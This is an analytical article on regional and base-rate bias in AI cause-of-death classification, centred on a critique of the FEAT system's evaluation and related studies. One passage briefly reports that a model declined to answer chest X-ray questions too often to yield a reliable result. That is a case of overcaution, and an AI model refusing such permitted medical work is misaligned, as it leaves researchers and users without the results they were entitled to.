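Missing labels are harder to detect than a shortage of files, because a model that reproduces the gaps can still get an excellent score. In an invented example, drug overdoses cause 10% of deaths in both a city and a rural district. Only toxicology can identify them, and examiners order it for 90% of urban deaths and 30% of rural ones, choosing cases without regard to the likely cause. The test is always accurate, but every undetected overdose goes into the record as a natural death.

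| Per 1,000 deaths | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| True overdoses | 100 | 100 |
| Overdoses in the record | 90 (9%) | 30 (3%) |
| Overdoses recorded as natural deaths | 10 | 70 |
| Score of a model that copies the record, judged by the record | 100% | 100% |
| Share of true overdoses that this model identifies | 90% | 30% |

Scored against the record, the copying model makes no mistakes in either place, although it misses 70 of every 100 rural overdoses. If another model correctly identified all 100, the evaluation would count 70 of them as false alarms, and a developer who chose between the two by score would keep the copying model.

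Hiding the location from the model removes the false difference between urban and rural areas, but it does not recover the missing deaths. With equal numbers of urban and rural files, the combined record contains 6% overdoses, so a model that cannot tell the two areas apart would estimate an average of 6% for both, which is still too low in each.

The missing labels also undermine the base-rate correction. If findings are five times as likely after an overdose as otherwise, the true rural base rate of 10% gives a 36% probability of overdose. A developer who takes the rural base rate from the record would use 3% and get 13%, because the record misses overdoses that were never tested for.

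Real examiners do not choose cases for testing at random. If they test the deaths that look most like overdoses, they will find more than 30% of the overdoses, and the gap between the two areas may be smaller than in the table. The overdoses they miss will then be the least typical ones, such as those of elderly people with a known illness, and the model will learn that such people rarely die of overdoses.

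A similar problem affects predictions of crime. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, trained models on data from Bristol, England, for 2016 to 2021 and predicted each ward's crime rate for 2022. Their best model explained 94% of the variation between wards, with an average error of 3.5 crimes per 1,000 people. The models' errors were generally larger in wards with fewer white residents. The study measured errors against official figures, so it could not detect crimes missing from those figures.

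### Examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up misleading proportions from its prompt, the text users give it, without any further training. Users often include a few solved cases in the prompt to show the model the kind of answer they want. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, favoured whichever answer was most common among these examples, which they call majority label bias. A small version of GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers on 50.2% of factual questions, although one of those answers was correct for only 24.7% of them.

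The order of the examples also affected the model's answers. When the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, three positive examples followed by a negative one led the model to answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Rearranging one set of examples moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 was also more likely to output words that were common in its training text. In a test with equal numbers of items from 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A similar bias could favour "heart disease" over the name of an uncommon insecticide even before the model is given any case files.

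Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, tested whether models that read medical images behave the same way, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. As the researchers raised the share of malignant lesions among the example images, the models diagnosed malignancy more often in new images, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same tendency with collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer too often for a reliable result.

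The models also learned a separate rate of disease for each group of patients. When malignancy was more common among the example patients with one skin tone, the models diagnosed it more often in new patients with that skin tone. The difference between groups reached about 30 percentage points for skin lesions, but only about 10 between men and women for chest X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference was larger for skin lesions because the models recognised skin tone easily but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

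Balanced examples did not always prevent bias. Without examples, GPT-4o's predictions differed little between skin tones. When given examples with equal malignancy rates across skin tones, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin. The test sets were small, with 104 skin images and 100 chest patients, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

It is unclear whether better models will be more or less prone to these effects. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions depended less on the majority answer among four examples. Xu and colleagues expect the group effect to grow as models get better at recognising groups. Both could be right, because a model might be little affected by an uneven set of four film reviews and still pick up a consistent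 pattern among patients.

If the examples are a fair sample of an office's current cases, their proportions give the model the local base rate, and following them can be appropriate. It becomes a problem when the examples come from somewhere else, or when a program such as FEAT selects them automatically from an uneven archive.

Such programs usually convert each file into a list of numbers and retrieve the files whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that in health records, cases from the most common category can dominate this search and make the matches worse. Suppose the archive holds the hundred city files from the first section, 95 labelled "heart disease" and five labelled "poisoning", and the search cannot tell them apart. If it picks five as examples, there is a 77% chance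 that none is a poisoning. In that case, the model would be given five confident opinions of heart disease alongside the farmer's file.

### Models that learn from their own conclusions

When people act on a model's output, the results enter the files that developers use to train its successor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as a situation in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. In such a loop, an error can persist through retraining or grow.

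The best-known demonstration concerns predictive policing software, which uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated using one such program, PredPol, for drug crime in Oakland, California. The program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the simulated rate of drug use.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the result with a simple mathematical model. A jar contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and a single officer patrols the area it represents. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the jar. The other area gets no new ball, because no officer was there to see a crime.

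If the crime rate is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second area. If the rates are equal, the officer never learns this from the jar, and the final split depends on the starting balls and on chance. An officer who chose areas at random would learn the true rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens the runaway effect but does not remove it.

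Toxicology could produce the same kind of loop. In the invented example's rural district, the record attributes 3% of deaths to overdose, so a model trained on it gives rural deaths low overdose scores. If the district relies on those scores and cuts testing from 30% of deaths to 20%, the next record will attribute only 2% of deaths to overdose, and the next model's scores will be lower again. Relatives who mention missing pills, or police who find a syringe, would prompt some tests regardless of the score. Like residents' reports in the policing model, this information would slow the decline but might not stop it.

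A model can also become less accurate when its decisions change the outcomes it learns from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a content recommendation platform where a positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely and a negative decision made it 20% less likely. The model started without bias, but as it retrained on the outcomes it had influenced, its errors grew until its estimates settled at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

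Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that when doctors change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change the outcomes recorded in later files. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that this feedback can run in two directions. If doctors give up on a patient because the model predicted death, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. If they respond with treatment that saves the patient, the model appears to have been wrong.

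Successful treatment can therefore make the next model worse. Suppose certain blood results reliably predict death, and doctors learn to treat every patient who has them. In the new records, patients with those results tend to survive, so a model retrained on these records will no longer predict death from them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* makes the same point about clinical software in general, and concludes that existing updating methods do not deal with the problem.

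HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes how Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues estimated the size of the effect. They simulated the use of prediction models with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions in two health systems. After retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly left unflagged. Because the use was simulated, the result shows that the danger is plausible but doesn't measure how often it happens in real hospitals.

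Using one model can also distort the training data for another. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors act on its warnings, they prevent some deaths as well as some cases of sepsis, which changes the records someone might later use to train a model to predict death. A hospital's records can therefore be unsuitable for training a mortality model even if the hospital has never used one.

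In death investigation, a model's output cannot change the outcome, but it can change the recorded cause of death, and so the labels used to train later models. Suppose that 30 of every 100 deaths like the farmer's are poisonings, and that local examiners recognise 20 of them without a model. A model then drafts "heart disease" for all 100, and the examiners accept that draft in half of the 20 cases they would have recognised. The record now contains 10 poisonings instead of 20. A later model trained on these files would start from a base rate of 10%, when the true rate is 30%.

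When a hospital patient survives despite a prediction of death, the survival is evidence against the prediction. The farmer's file would contain no such evidence, because developers would use the examiner's signed opinion as the label when scoring the next model. Only a later toxicology result, a confession or a second autopsy could show that the opinion was wrong.

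## What did the test of the FEAT cause-of-death system show about regional bias?

Shen and colleagues tested FEAT on 1,009 deaths and found that it outscored three other AI systems on cases from each of the six institutions that had supplied its files. They also claim that its design ensures "equitable performance across urban and rural jurisdictions". No result in their paper supports that claim, because none compares urban deaths with rural ones. The test also left out poorly documented deaths, where regional bias is most likely to cause mistakes.

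### From case file to draft opinion

In FEAT, a language model called the Planner breaks each case into tasks, such as looking for signs of poisoning or reviewing the medical history. Other models, called Local Solvers, carry out the tasks. They can search the web, medical research papers and forensic textbooks, or query a separate medical language model. A memory module stores their findings and filters out any that repeat earlier ones or contradict the case file. If something seems to be missing, it sends the case back to the Planner.

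Another component, the Global Solver, then writes a long analysis, which an expert can revise. Finally, a smaller model condenses the analysis into a short conclusion on the cause of death. To make the smaller model, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on 6,739 past analyses and the conclusions experts had drawn from them.

Parts of this design could help in a case like the farmer's. The Planner may list poisoning as something to check even if most similar deaths were attributed to heart disease, and a note about missing toxicology could prompt the examiner to order the test. The consistency check would help less, since nothing in his file contradicts heart disease.

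### Four past opinions as examples

Before writing, the Global Solver searches the same 6,739 analyses for past opinions to use as examples. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. FEAT computes an embedding for each sentence and each summary paragraph of its findings, and retrieves the two closest past analyses for each. It then counts how often each analysis came up and puts the four most frequent ones in the prompt.

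Common causes of death could dominate this search, as in the earlier example of the hundred city files, because sentences about ordinary findings such as heavy lungs would match far more heart-disease analyses than analyses of rarer causes. *IM-Context* (2024) describes the same problem in models that predict numbers from retrieved examples. It adds a second version of the archive that over-represents scarce kinds of example, and retrieving from both versions reduced errors for those kinds.

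The count could also have the opposite effect. If hundreds of heart-disease analyses match the ordinary sentences equally well, each gets only a vote or two, while two or three analyses of insecticide poisoning might get all the votes from the sentences that mention pesticide. Which effect is stronger depends on the archive and on how the findings are worded, so finding out requires an experiment.

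Shen and colleagues removed FEAT's tools, varied the depth of planning and compared different final models, but they left the retrieval step unchanged, so they did not test its effect. They describe the archive as purely a stylistic reference because its analyses come without the underlying evidence. But each analysis still contains an expert's reasoning for a cause of death, so retrieving four analyses that conclude heart disease gives the model four examples with the same answer.

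It is uncertain how much this would affect FEAT. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested language models with eight examples at a time on 197 tasks with two possible answers. An uneven split between the two answers in the examples made little difference unless one answer had only one example or none. That result may not apply to FEAT, whose test used 15 causes of death, because with four examples at least 11 causes have no example. Xu and colleagues found that models reading medical images followed the proportions in their examples much more closely.

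### Which deaths the test covered

Shen and colleagues collected files on 7,748 death investigations from six institutions in five provinces, none of them in south-west or north-east China. Sun Yat-sen University's centre supplied 37% of the files. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume each institution's share of the test cases matched its share of the 7,748 files.

| Institution | Province | Files | Test cases (estimate) | Test cases per cause (estimate) |
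|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Yat-sen University | Guangdong | 2,851 | 371 | 25 |
| Hebei Medical University | Hebei | 1,847 | 241 | 16 |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | Shaanxi | 864 | 113 | 8 |
| Shaanxi Baimei institute | Shaanxi | 739 | 96 | 6 |
| Xinxiang Medical University | Henan | 735 | 96 | 6 |
| Jining Medical University | Shandong | 712 | 93 | 6 |

An AI classifier sorted the files by completeness and clarity, and senior pathologists reviewed its work. This process identified 5,068 files with full documentation and a clear cause of death in one of the 15 categories. The other 2,680, about 35% of the files collected, were less complete or had infrequent causes, and Shen and colleagues grouped them as "Other". They split the 5,068 files at random into 4,059 for training and 1,009 for testing, with the same proportions of causes in each set. They used the "Other" files only for training.

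The farmer's file, with no toxicology result, would probably have ended up in "Other". FEAT could have learned from it, but the test would not have shown how FEAT handles such a file. Shen and colleagues tested FEAT only on complete and unambiguous cases, where the evidence is strongest and a misleading base rate does the least damage. This filter may also have removed more files from institutions with poorer records, but the paper does not report how many files each site lost.

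All poisonings share one category, so a good average for poisoning could hide poor results for a particular pesticide. Rarer causes outside the 15 categories were not scored.

Even the causes that received scores had few test cases at each institution. Six institutions and 15 causes make 90 combinations, with an average of 11 test cases each. At the three smallest institutions the average is about six, so one unusual case can noticeably change the result, and the true figure for any one combination is very uncertain.

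### Scores at the six institutions

Shen and colleagues compared FEAT with MedAgent, an earlier system in which several AI "experts" debate a case, and with two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the long analysis, FEAT scored 83.2% to 91.5% depending on the institution, 1.2 to 3.0 points above the best rival. For the short conclusion, it scored 76.5% to 90.0%, compared with 70.4% to 81.6% for the best rival. The average gain for conclusions was 10.7%, and FEAT's lead was statistically significant at every institution.

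This is good evidence that FEAT's advantage extended beyond one region. The institutions differ in terminology and record-keeping, so a system that worked well only on Guangdong's files would probably not have led at all six.

However, FEAT did not perform equally well at every institution, even if it led at all of them. Its conclusion scores differed by 13.5 points between the best and worst institutions, compared with 11.2 points for the best rival, so it did not narrow the gap between sites. Its lead was also smaller than average at the institution where it scored lowest. FEAT scored 76.5% there, and the best rival scored at least 70.4% at every site, so the lead was at most 6.1 points. This is below the average gain of 10.7%, whether that figure means percentage points or a relative increase.

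The gap between institutions does not prove bias, because some may have had harder cases or more unusual wording in their reference opinions. The significance tests do not help to distinguish these explanations, because each compares FEAT with a competing system at the same institution.

FEAT also had an advantage over its rivals because it was trained on thousands of opinions written at these same institutions. Shen and colleagues attribute part of its consistency to "alignment with local narrative styles and terminologies". They call the test data "previously unseen", but only the individual cases were new to FEAT, not the institutions. To measure how FEAT performs at an unfamiliar institution, they would have had to exclude one from training and test on its files. FEAT might still have beaten its rivals there, but probably by a smaller margin.

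### What the scores measure

The score measures how similar the embedding of FEAT's text is to that of the expert's text, so an average of 85% does not mean that FEAT found the right cause in 85% of cases. "Acute heart failure due to coronary disease" and "acute respiratory failure due to organophosphate poisoning" name different causes, but they could get a fairly high similarity score because they have the same structure and share several words.

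One component experiment suggests that wording may explain part of FEAT's lead. Shen and colleagues gave six models the same long analyses and asked each for a short conclusion. The fine-tuned model they chose for FEAT scored 0.839 for similarity, against 0.793 for GPT-4o. The gap was wider on a measure of shared words, at 0.586 against 0.446. These scores don't show whether the fine-tuned model named the right cause more often or learned to phrase conclusions as the experts do.

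Studies of other medical texts show why the distinction matters:

- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Rarities*, point out that general similarity measures can treat psoriasis and eczema as close although they are different diseases. They used a language model to judge whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. On 6,354 difficult skin cases, the best of 22 models named the correct diagnosis only 26% of the time.
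- *QureRadEmbed* (2026) compared similarity scores for radiology reports with counts of clinically significant errors. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, six embedding models scored between 0.21 and 0.39. The model that FEAT's test relied on was not among them.
- *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) examined answers to medical questions from three language models. Between 15% and 65% of the answers, depending on the model, were highly similar to the reference and also contained factual contradictions.

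Shen and colleagues could have measured correctness more directly. Every test case was already labeled with one of the 15 causes, so they could have counted how many of each institution's poisonings FEAT attributed to another cause. This is the error that threatens the farmer, and an average similarity score can hide it.

Experts can also score conclusions separately from reasoning, as two senior forensic pathologists did for four language models on 118 Chinese cases in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The models differed significantly in the quality of their reasoning but not in the accuracy of their conclusions, which suggests that a well-argued text is a poor guide to whether the stated cause of death is right. For all four models, the pathologists also agreed more closely about conclusions than about reasoning.

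The pathologists found factual errors in roughly a fifth to a third of the reports, a wide range because the paper's counts and percentages do not match. In one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro described grazes as scalds from hot water, although the tissue examination had ruled out burns. The study by Fu and colleagues improves on FEAT's scoring, but it does not answer the question about rural deaths because it used complete cases selected from an official library and did not compare regions.

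### What the pathologists judged

Shen and colleagues also asked four forensic pathologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to judge FEAT's work. The pathologists assessed two separate sets of 125 test cases. For the first set, they compared three texts without knowing which was which: FEAT's own draft, a version that doctoral students in forensic medicine had revised with FEAT, and the original expert opinion.

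On questions about quality, the revised version scored 6.8% higher than FEAT's own draft and 5.4% higher than the original opinion. It also had the fewest problems, such as inaccuracies and omissions. This is encouraging for human review, but the test did not include students working without FEAT, so the improvement over the original opinions may come partly from having a second person work on the case. The pathologists also judged the quality of the text, so the results do not show how often a student corrected a wrong cause of death, or whether a busy examiner would do as well.

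For the second set, the pathologists rated only FEAT's unrevised drafts. They gave the top rating for understanding of the case, adherence to standards, reasoning and consideration of alternative causes 78% to 85% of the time. They were more cautious about using the drafts directly, with 33.2% of ratings "fully usable" and 64.4% "partially usable".

All four pathologists came from institutions in the paper's author list, and one of them, Hebei Medical University, supplied 1,847 of the files. Hiding the source of each text reduces the risk of favouritism, though a distinctive writing style could still reveal the source. A panel with no connection to the project would have been more convincing.

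The pathologists found little sign of bias. They gave the worst rating for inaccuracy, bias or potential harm in fewer than 5% of assessments. In the comparison, FEAT's unrevised drafts did 0.3% worse than the original opinions on demographic bias and potential harm. Neither bias question mentioned region or rural residence. The first mentioned gender, race, age "or other factors", and the second mentioned age, gender, culture and ethnicity.

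Adding those words to the questions would not have been enough. A pathologist who reads one draft at a time can spot a prejudiced remark, but not a tendency to miss poisonings in one district. To detect that tendency, someone must compare many drafts with the true causes, separately for each place. With 125 cases spread over 90 combinations of site and cause, neither set was large enough for that comparison.

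### The claim about urban and rural areas

Shen and colleagues base their claim of equitable performance mainly on FEAT's design. The system adapts its plan to each case, consults reference works and produces a draft in under ten minutes. These features could help an inexperienced examiner in an understaffed county more than they would help a university specialist. But a rural office could find FEAT very useful and still get wrong answers from it more often than a city office does.

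All six institutions are in cities, but their archives probably include some deaths from surrounding villages, so Shen and colleagues might have been able to score urban and rural deaths separately. That comparison does not appear in the main results or in the supplementary tables on tools and planning depth, and the supplementary figures for the method reproduce the instructions given to the models.

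No later version with such results seems to have appeared by the end of 2025. In late December, dblp, an index of computer science publications, listed FEAT only as a 2025 preprint, though the index might miss a version in a medical journal.

The paper describes the results as strong support for using FEAT across China. It also acknowledges that the system does not yet meet Chinese legal requirements for court testimony or death certification, and that experts must check its conclusions. The test justifies further trials because FEAT did better than its rivals on well-documented cases from all six institutions.

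An urban–rural comparison within the existing test set would probably still overstate FEAT's accuracy, because a village death with a full autopsy and toxicology report is much easier to classify than one with neither. A fairer test would use files from village and county offices as they stood when the examiner needed an opinion, including any gaps. The correct answers would come from laboratory results or other strong evidence obtained later and withheld from FEAT.

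## What has been measured in other AI systems that classify deaths?

The clearest published breakdown by cause comes from South Korea, where the national statistics office, Statistics Korea, assigns every death an underlying cause, meaning the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. In *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea*, Lee and Im (2025) trained language models to assign this cause from the text of death certificates and tested them on 306,898 certificates from 2022. One model agreed with the office's existing coding software 95.35% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.50.

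F1 scores a model from 0 to 1 on a single category. It is high only if the model finds most of the deaths that belong in the category and adds few that don't. Macro F1 is the plain average over all categories, so a code with five deaths counts as much as one with 20,000. In the Korean test, 410 of the 1,026 codes scored zero because the model classified none of their deaths correctly. With 40% of the codes at zero, the macro F1 could not have exceeded 0.60 even if the model had been perfect on the rest.

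These failures barely affected accuracy because the 410 codes contain so few deaths. An accuracy of 95.35% leaves about 14,300 errors, so the failed codes cannot average more than about 35 deaths each. (Lee and Im count 18,116 errors, which does not fit their accuracy figure, but even that number would only raise the average to 44.)

Lee and Im attribute most of the errors to rare diseases with too little training data, such as cholera. Unreliable codes were also especially common for injury and poisoning, pregnancy and childbirth, and conditions of newborns, for which coders need more information than the certificate gives. Statistics Korea normally checks its software's provisional codes against 22 kinds of other records, including police investigations and autopsy reports. To train this model, Lee and Im kept only certificates on which the provisional code matched the final one. This excluded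 deaths that were recoded because of a police or autopsy report, probably including many injuries and poisonings.

The 95.35% also measures agreement with software that reads only the certificate. Lee and Im trained another model to predict the final official cause, and it was right for 62.65% of deaths, with a macro F1 of 0.15. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to external causes of death, such as injuries. A model cannot recover a police finding from a certificate that does not mention it.

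When a certificate listed a common condition such as sepsis, the model tended to err toward the code it had seen more often in training. For example, deaths with sepsis, pneumonia and an inflamed spine on the certificate belong under spinal infections, but the model put them under "unspecified" spinal inflammation because certificates with that code often mention sepsis. It also coded kidney failure caused by diabetes as diabetes without complications.

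Lee and Im write that there was "no bias in data collection or analysis" because the Korean data cover deaths from the whole country. National coverage largely prevents selection bias in which deaths are recorded. But rare causes are still rare in a complete file, and certificates for deaths at home may contain less detail than those from hospitals. Lee and Im give no results by region or place of death, so the effect of this difference in detail is unknown.

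A model trained on medical dictionaries instead of past certificates showed the opposite pattern, with a macro F1 (0.925) higher than its accuracy (79.5%). Its task was easier in one respect, since it coded single conditions rather than whole certificates, and the macro F1 may leave out codes that the model never returned. Still, the result fits the idea that models handle rare codes better when the training data do not reflect how often people die of each cause.

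### Swapping training data between American states

Unlike South Korea, where one office applies one set of rules, the US National Violent Death Reporting System depends on staff in each state, who read death certificates, coroners' records and police reports and then code the circumstances of each death. A second person codes only 5% of cases. *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the states code deaths the same way. It used 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2020 and three labels, which record whether the person had a family, mental health or physical health crisis in the two weeks before death.

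For each label, the procedure had four steps:

1. Choose a target state, and take equal numbers of its suicides with and without the crisis.
2. Draw samples of the same size from the other states, and set aside some records from both sources for testing.
3. Train one model only on records from the other states, and further models on a mixture that includes the target state, keeping the training sets the same size.
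4. Compare the models' F1 scores on the target state's test records and on those of the other states.

Adding the target state's records to the training data raised F1 by an average of 5.4% on that state's test records and lowered it by 1.1% on other states' records. The source of the training records should make little difference if all states applied the same rules. The pattern was strongest for physical health crises, where F1 rose on the target state's own records in 36 of 43 states, compared with about a third of states for family and mental health crises.

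These score changes are weak evidence of inconsistent coding. A model may do better on Ohio's records after training on some of them because it has learned local phrasing, even if Ohio's coders follow the same rules as coders in other states. The mixed training sets also contain fewer records from the other states, so a small drop in scores on those records is unsurprising.

The search for individual wrong labels is more convincing. Wang and colleagues mixed the records of Ohio or Colorado with those of other states and divided them into five parts. They trained a model on four parts, used it to predict the labels in the fifth, and rotated the parts until every record had a prediction. They repeated this five times with different random divisions and flagged a label if all five predictions contradicted it. In Ohio, this flagged 14.8% of the family labels, 13.9% of the physical health labels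 and 1.5% of the mental health labels. In Colorado, it flagged 7.7%, 4.9% and 2.0%, respectively.

Two trained annotators then checked Ohio's 159 flagged family labels against the coding manual and found that 89 were wrong. In 87 of these, the coder had recorded no family crisis although the notes described one. The corrections raised the number of family crises in Ohio's data from 470 to 555. Retraining with the corrected labels increased F1 from 0.679 to 0.714 on Ohio's test records and from 0.691 to 0.733 on other states' test records. The second gain matters more because it suggests that the corrections brought Ohio's labels closer to coding practice elsewhere.

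If coders in most states make the same mistake, a model trained on their labels will learn it, and the method will not flag it. Wang and colleagues did not check the unflagged labels, but a later study made a similar check. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared the coders' labels with those from the language model Llama-3-70B. For six labels on which the two often differed, an expert in suicide prevention read 300 narratives without seeing either answer. The coder's label did not fit the narrative in 38% of the cases where model and coder disagreed, and in 13% of those where they agreed.

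Disagreements are therefore useful for choosing which records to recheck, but most were not coding errors, and rechecking only disagreements would miss the 13%. Ranjit and colleagues also looked at why the model overlooked mental health problems and depressed mood. In 88% of the missed cases they examined, only one of the two narratives, the coroner's or the police's, contained the evidence. A state that often lacks one of these narratives would lose some of that evidence.

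Detection can differ by race as well as by place. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a 2022 study by Nusrat Rahman and colleagues, who used records from 37 states to look for probable suicides among deaths of undetermined intent. When the researchers used race-specific narratives, detection improved greatly for Black people and became comparable to detection for white people. A model trained on everyone's narratives together had probably learned mostly the signs common in white people's files.

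### Rare circumstances in the same records

The violent death records also show how performance depends on the number of examples. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) tests how well two models recognise 25 circumstances that require some inference from the text. One is RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The other is GPT-5.2, which had no training on the records but received the relevant part of the coding manual in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores for five of the circumstances.

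| Circumstance | Positive training cases | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | GPT-5.2 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse or neglect | 182 | 0.131 | 0.894 |
| Caregiver burden | 322 | 0.496 | 0.901 |
| Family stressor | 1,636 | 0.587 | 0.776 |
| Argument | 28,438 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Physical health problem | 37,582 | 0.925 | 0.800 |

The fine-tuned model did poorly on rare circumstances and well on common ones, while GPT-5.2's performance varied much less. This suggests that a general model with written rules can partly make up for a shortage of past cases. The general model still needs the rules, though. Coders record "household substance abuse" only if the victim was a child and someone else in the home used the substance. Given only the category's name, GPT-5.2 tended to count any mention of substance use and scored 0.309, compared with 0.812 when it had the manual.

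Martin and colleagues tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so the scores for rare circumstances would be lower in routine use. The full dataset has 191,696 narratives, of which about 300 involve abuse or neglect. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce about 9,600 false alarms, over thirty for every real case.

### Overdoses in other years and other counties

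In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify the drugs named in cause-of-death text. Their 35,433 records from 2020 came from nine counties and the state of Connecticut, but Cook County and Los Angeles County supplied 77% of them. One model, BioClinicalBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.998 on held-back records from the same areas. The finished model scored 0.966 on 3,335 records from 2023 and 2024, including some from counties not in the 2020 data.

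That drop means the share of records with an error rose about 22-fold, from 0.16% to 3.5%. The score for BERT, a similar model without the extra training on hospital notes, fell much further, from above 0.99 to 0.723. The two models had scored almost the same on the original data, so a test in the original areas would have given a buyer little reason to choose the one that did better on new records.

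Of the 116 new records that BioClinicalBERT misclassified, 84 had errors in "Others", the category Funnell and colleagues used for rare drugs, meaning those with fewer than 1,000 mentions. Usually the model had failed to recognise an unfamiliar drug name. It also missed some vague entries such as "drug(s) toxicity". This could lead to regional bias, because some offices name specific drugs much less often than others do.

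The test cannot separate the effect of place from that of time, because Cook County and Los Angeles appear in both datasets, the reported scores pool all the counties, and the drugs in circulation changed between 2020 and 2023. The task was also fairly easy. Someone had already written the answer into the text, so a model of this kind cannot find an overdose that the examiner missed.

Reports by investigators at the scene are a harder test, because they are usually available before the toxicology results. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* describes a system that extracts sentences about signs such as injection equipment or a history of drug use. A language model then uses these sentences and the full report to predict whether the death is an overdose. The researchers compared the predictions with the final certification, which was based on evidence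 that the model did not have. The best version reached a macro F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.721 for a rule-based system already in use that relies on experts to annotate each report.

The results also show how much a score depends on case mix. The test reports fell into two groups, according to whether experts had annotated the signs in them.

| Test reports | Share certified as overdoses | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Model's accuracy | Model's macro F1 |
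|---|---|---|---|---|
| With expert annotations | 82% | 82% | 87% | 0.738 |
| Without expert annotations | 39% | 61% | 81% | 0.803 |

The model was more accurate on the annotated reports, but there it barely beat the simplest rule, which was to answer "overdose" every time. On the other reports it was less accurate, but its gain over the simplest rule was four times as large. Two offices with different proportions of overdoses could therefore report different accuracies for the same model even if it reads their files equally well.

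In one overdose that the model missed, investigators had found a cut straw, a loose pill and crushed powder, but the family denied any drug use. In another, the only evidence extracted was statements that the person did not use drugs and that no illicit drugs were at the scene. An early warning would be most valuable for unsuspected overdoses like these. All 9,263 reports in the study came from one jurisdiction, and the paper does not establish how well the system would work with another office's reports.

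### Causes of death from interviews with relatives

*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of assigning causes of death from verbal autopsies, using 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone from 2019 to 2022. Three were language models, which read the interviewer's account of each death. The other two, InterVA-5 and InSilicoVA, were older statistical programs that used answers to a fixed questionnaire.

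GPT-5 agreed best with physicians on individual deaths, scoring 0.71 after adjusting for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.61, GPT-3.5 scored 0.56, and both statistical programs scored 0.44. GPT-5's results were similar for adults (0.68), children (0.71) and newborns (0.65), but among adults, all the methods did worse as age rose from 12 to 59. Older adults more often have several illnesses at once, which may explain part of this decline.

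Results varied much more by cause. Every method scored between 0.79 and 0.99 for deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, but only between 0.26 and 0.50 for malaria in adults, although physicians usually agreed with each other about these malaria deaths. GPT-5 scored 0.82 for malaria in children. Malaria is Sierra Leone's leading cause of death, so a good overall average can hide a serious weakness in classifying adult malaria deaths.

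The sample covered about 660 small areas across the country, but Wen and colleagues do not report results by place. They tested only deaths for which two physicians had independently chosen the same cause group, which excluded about 42% of the 11,920 interviews. This exclusion makes the reference answers more reliable but removes the doubtful cases, much as FEAT's test did. The reference answers are still based on physicians' readings of interviews, without autopsy or laboratory results.

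Chen and colleagues do report results by place, and their study used stricter clinical evidence for the true causes of death. Their interviews came from six sites in four countries, and they tested methods on each site after training or adjusting them only on data from the other five. GPT-5 named the right cause for 48.6% of adults, 50.5% of children and 53.5% of newborns, averaged over the sites. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Sierra Leone, partly because this study had 34 possible causes for adult deaths and the Sierra Leone study had 19.

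Chen and colleagues also measured how well each method estimated the proportion of deaths from each cause, which is what health ministries mostly need. A score of 1 means the estimated proportions match the true ones exactly. The adjustment in the third column moved GPT-5's estimates towards the mix of causes at the other five sites.

| Site (adult deaths) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, adjusted | Statistical model (LCVA) |
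|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, India | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Bohol, Philippines | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Dar es Salaam, Tanzania | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
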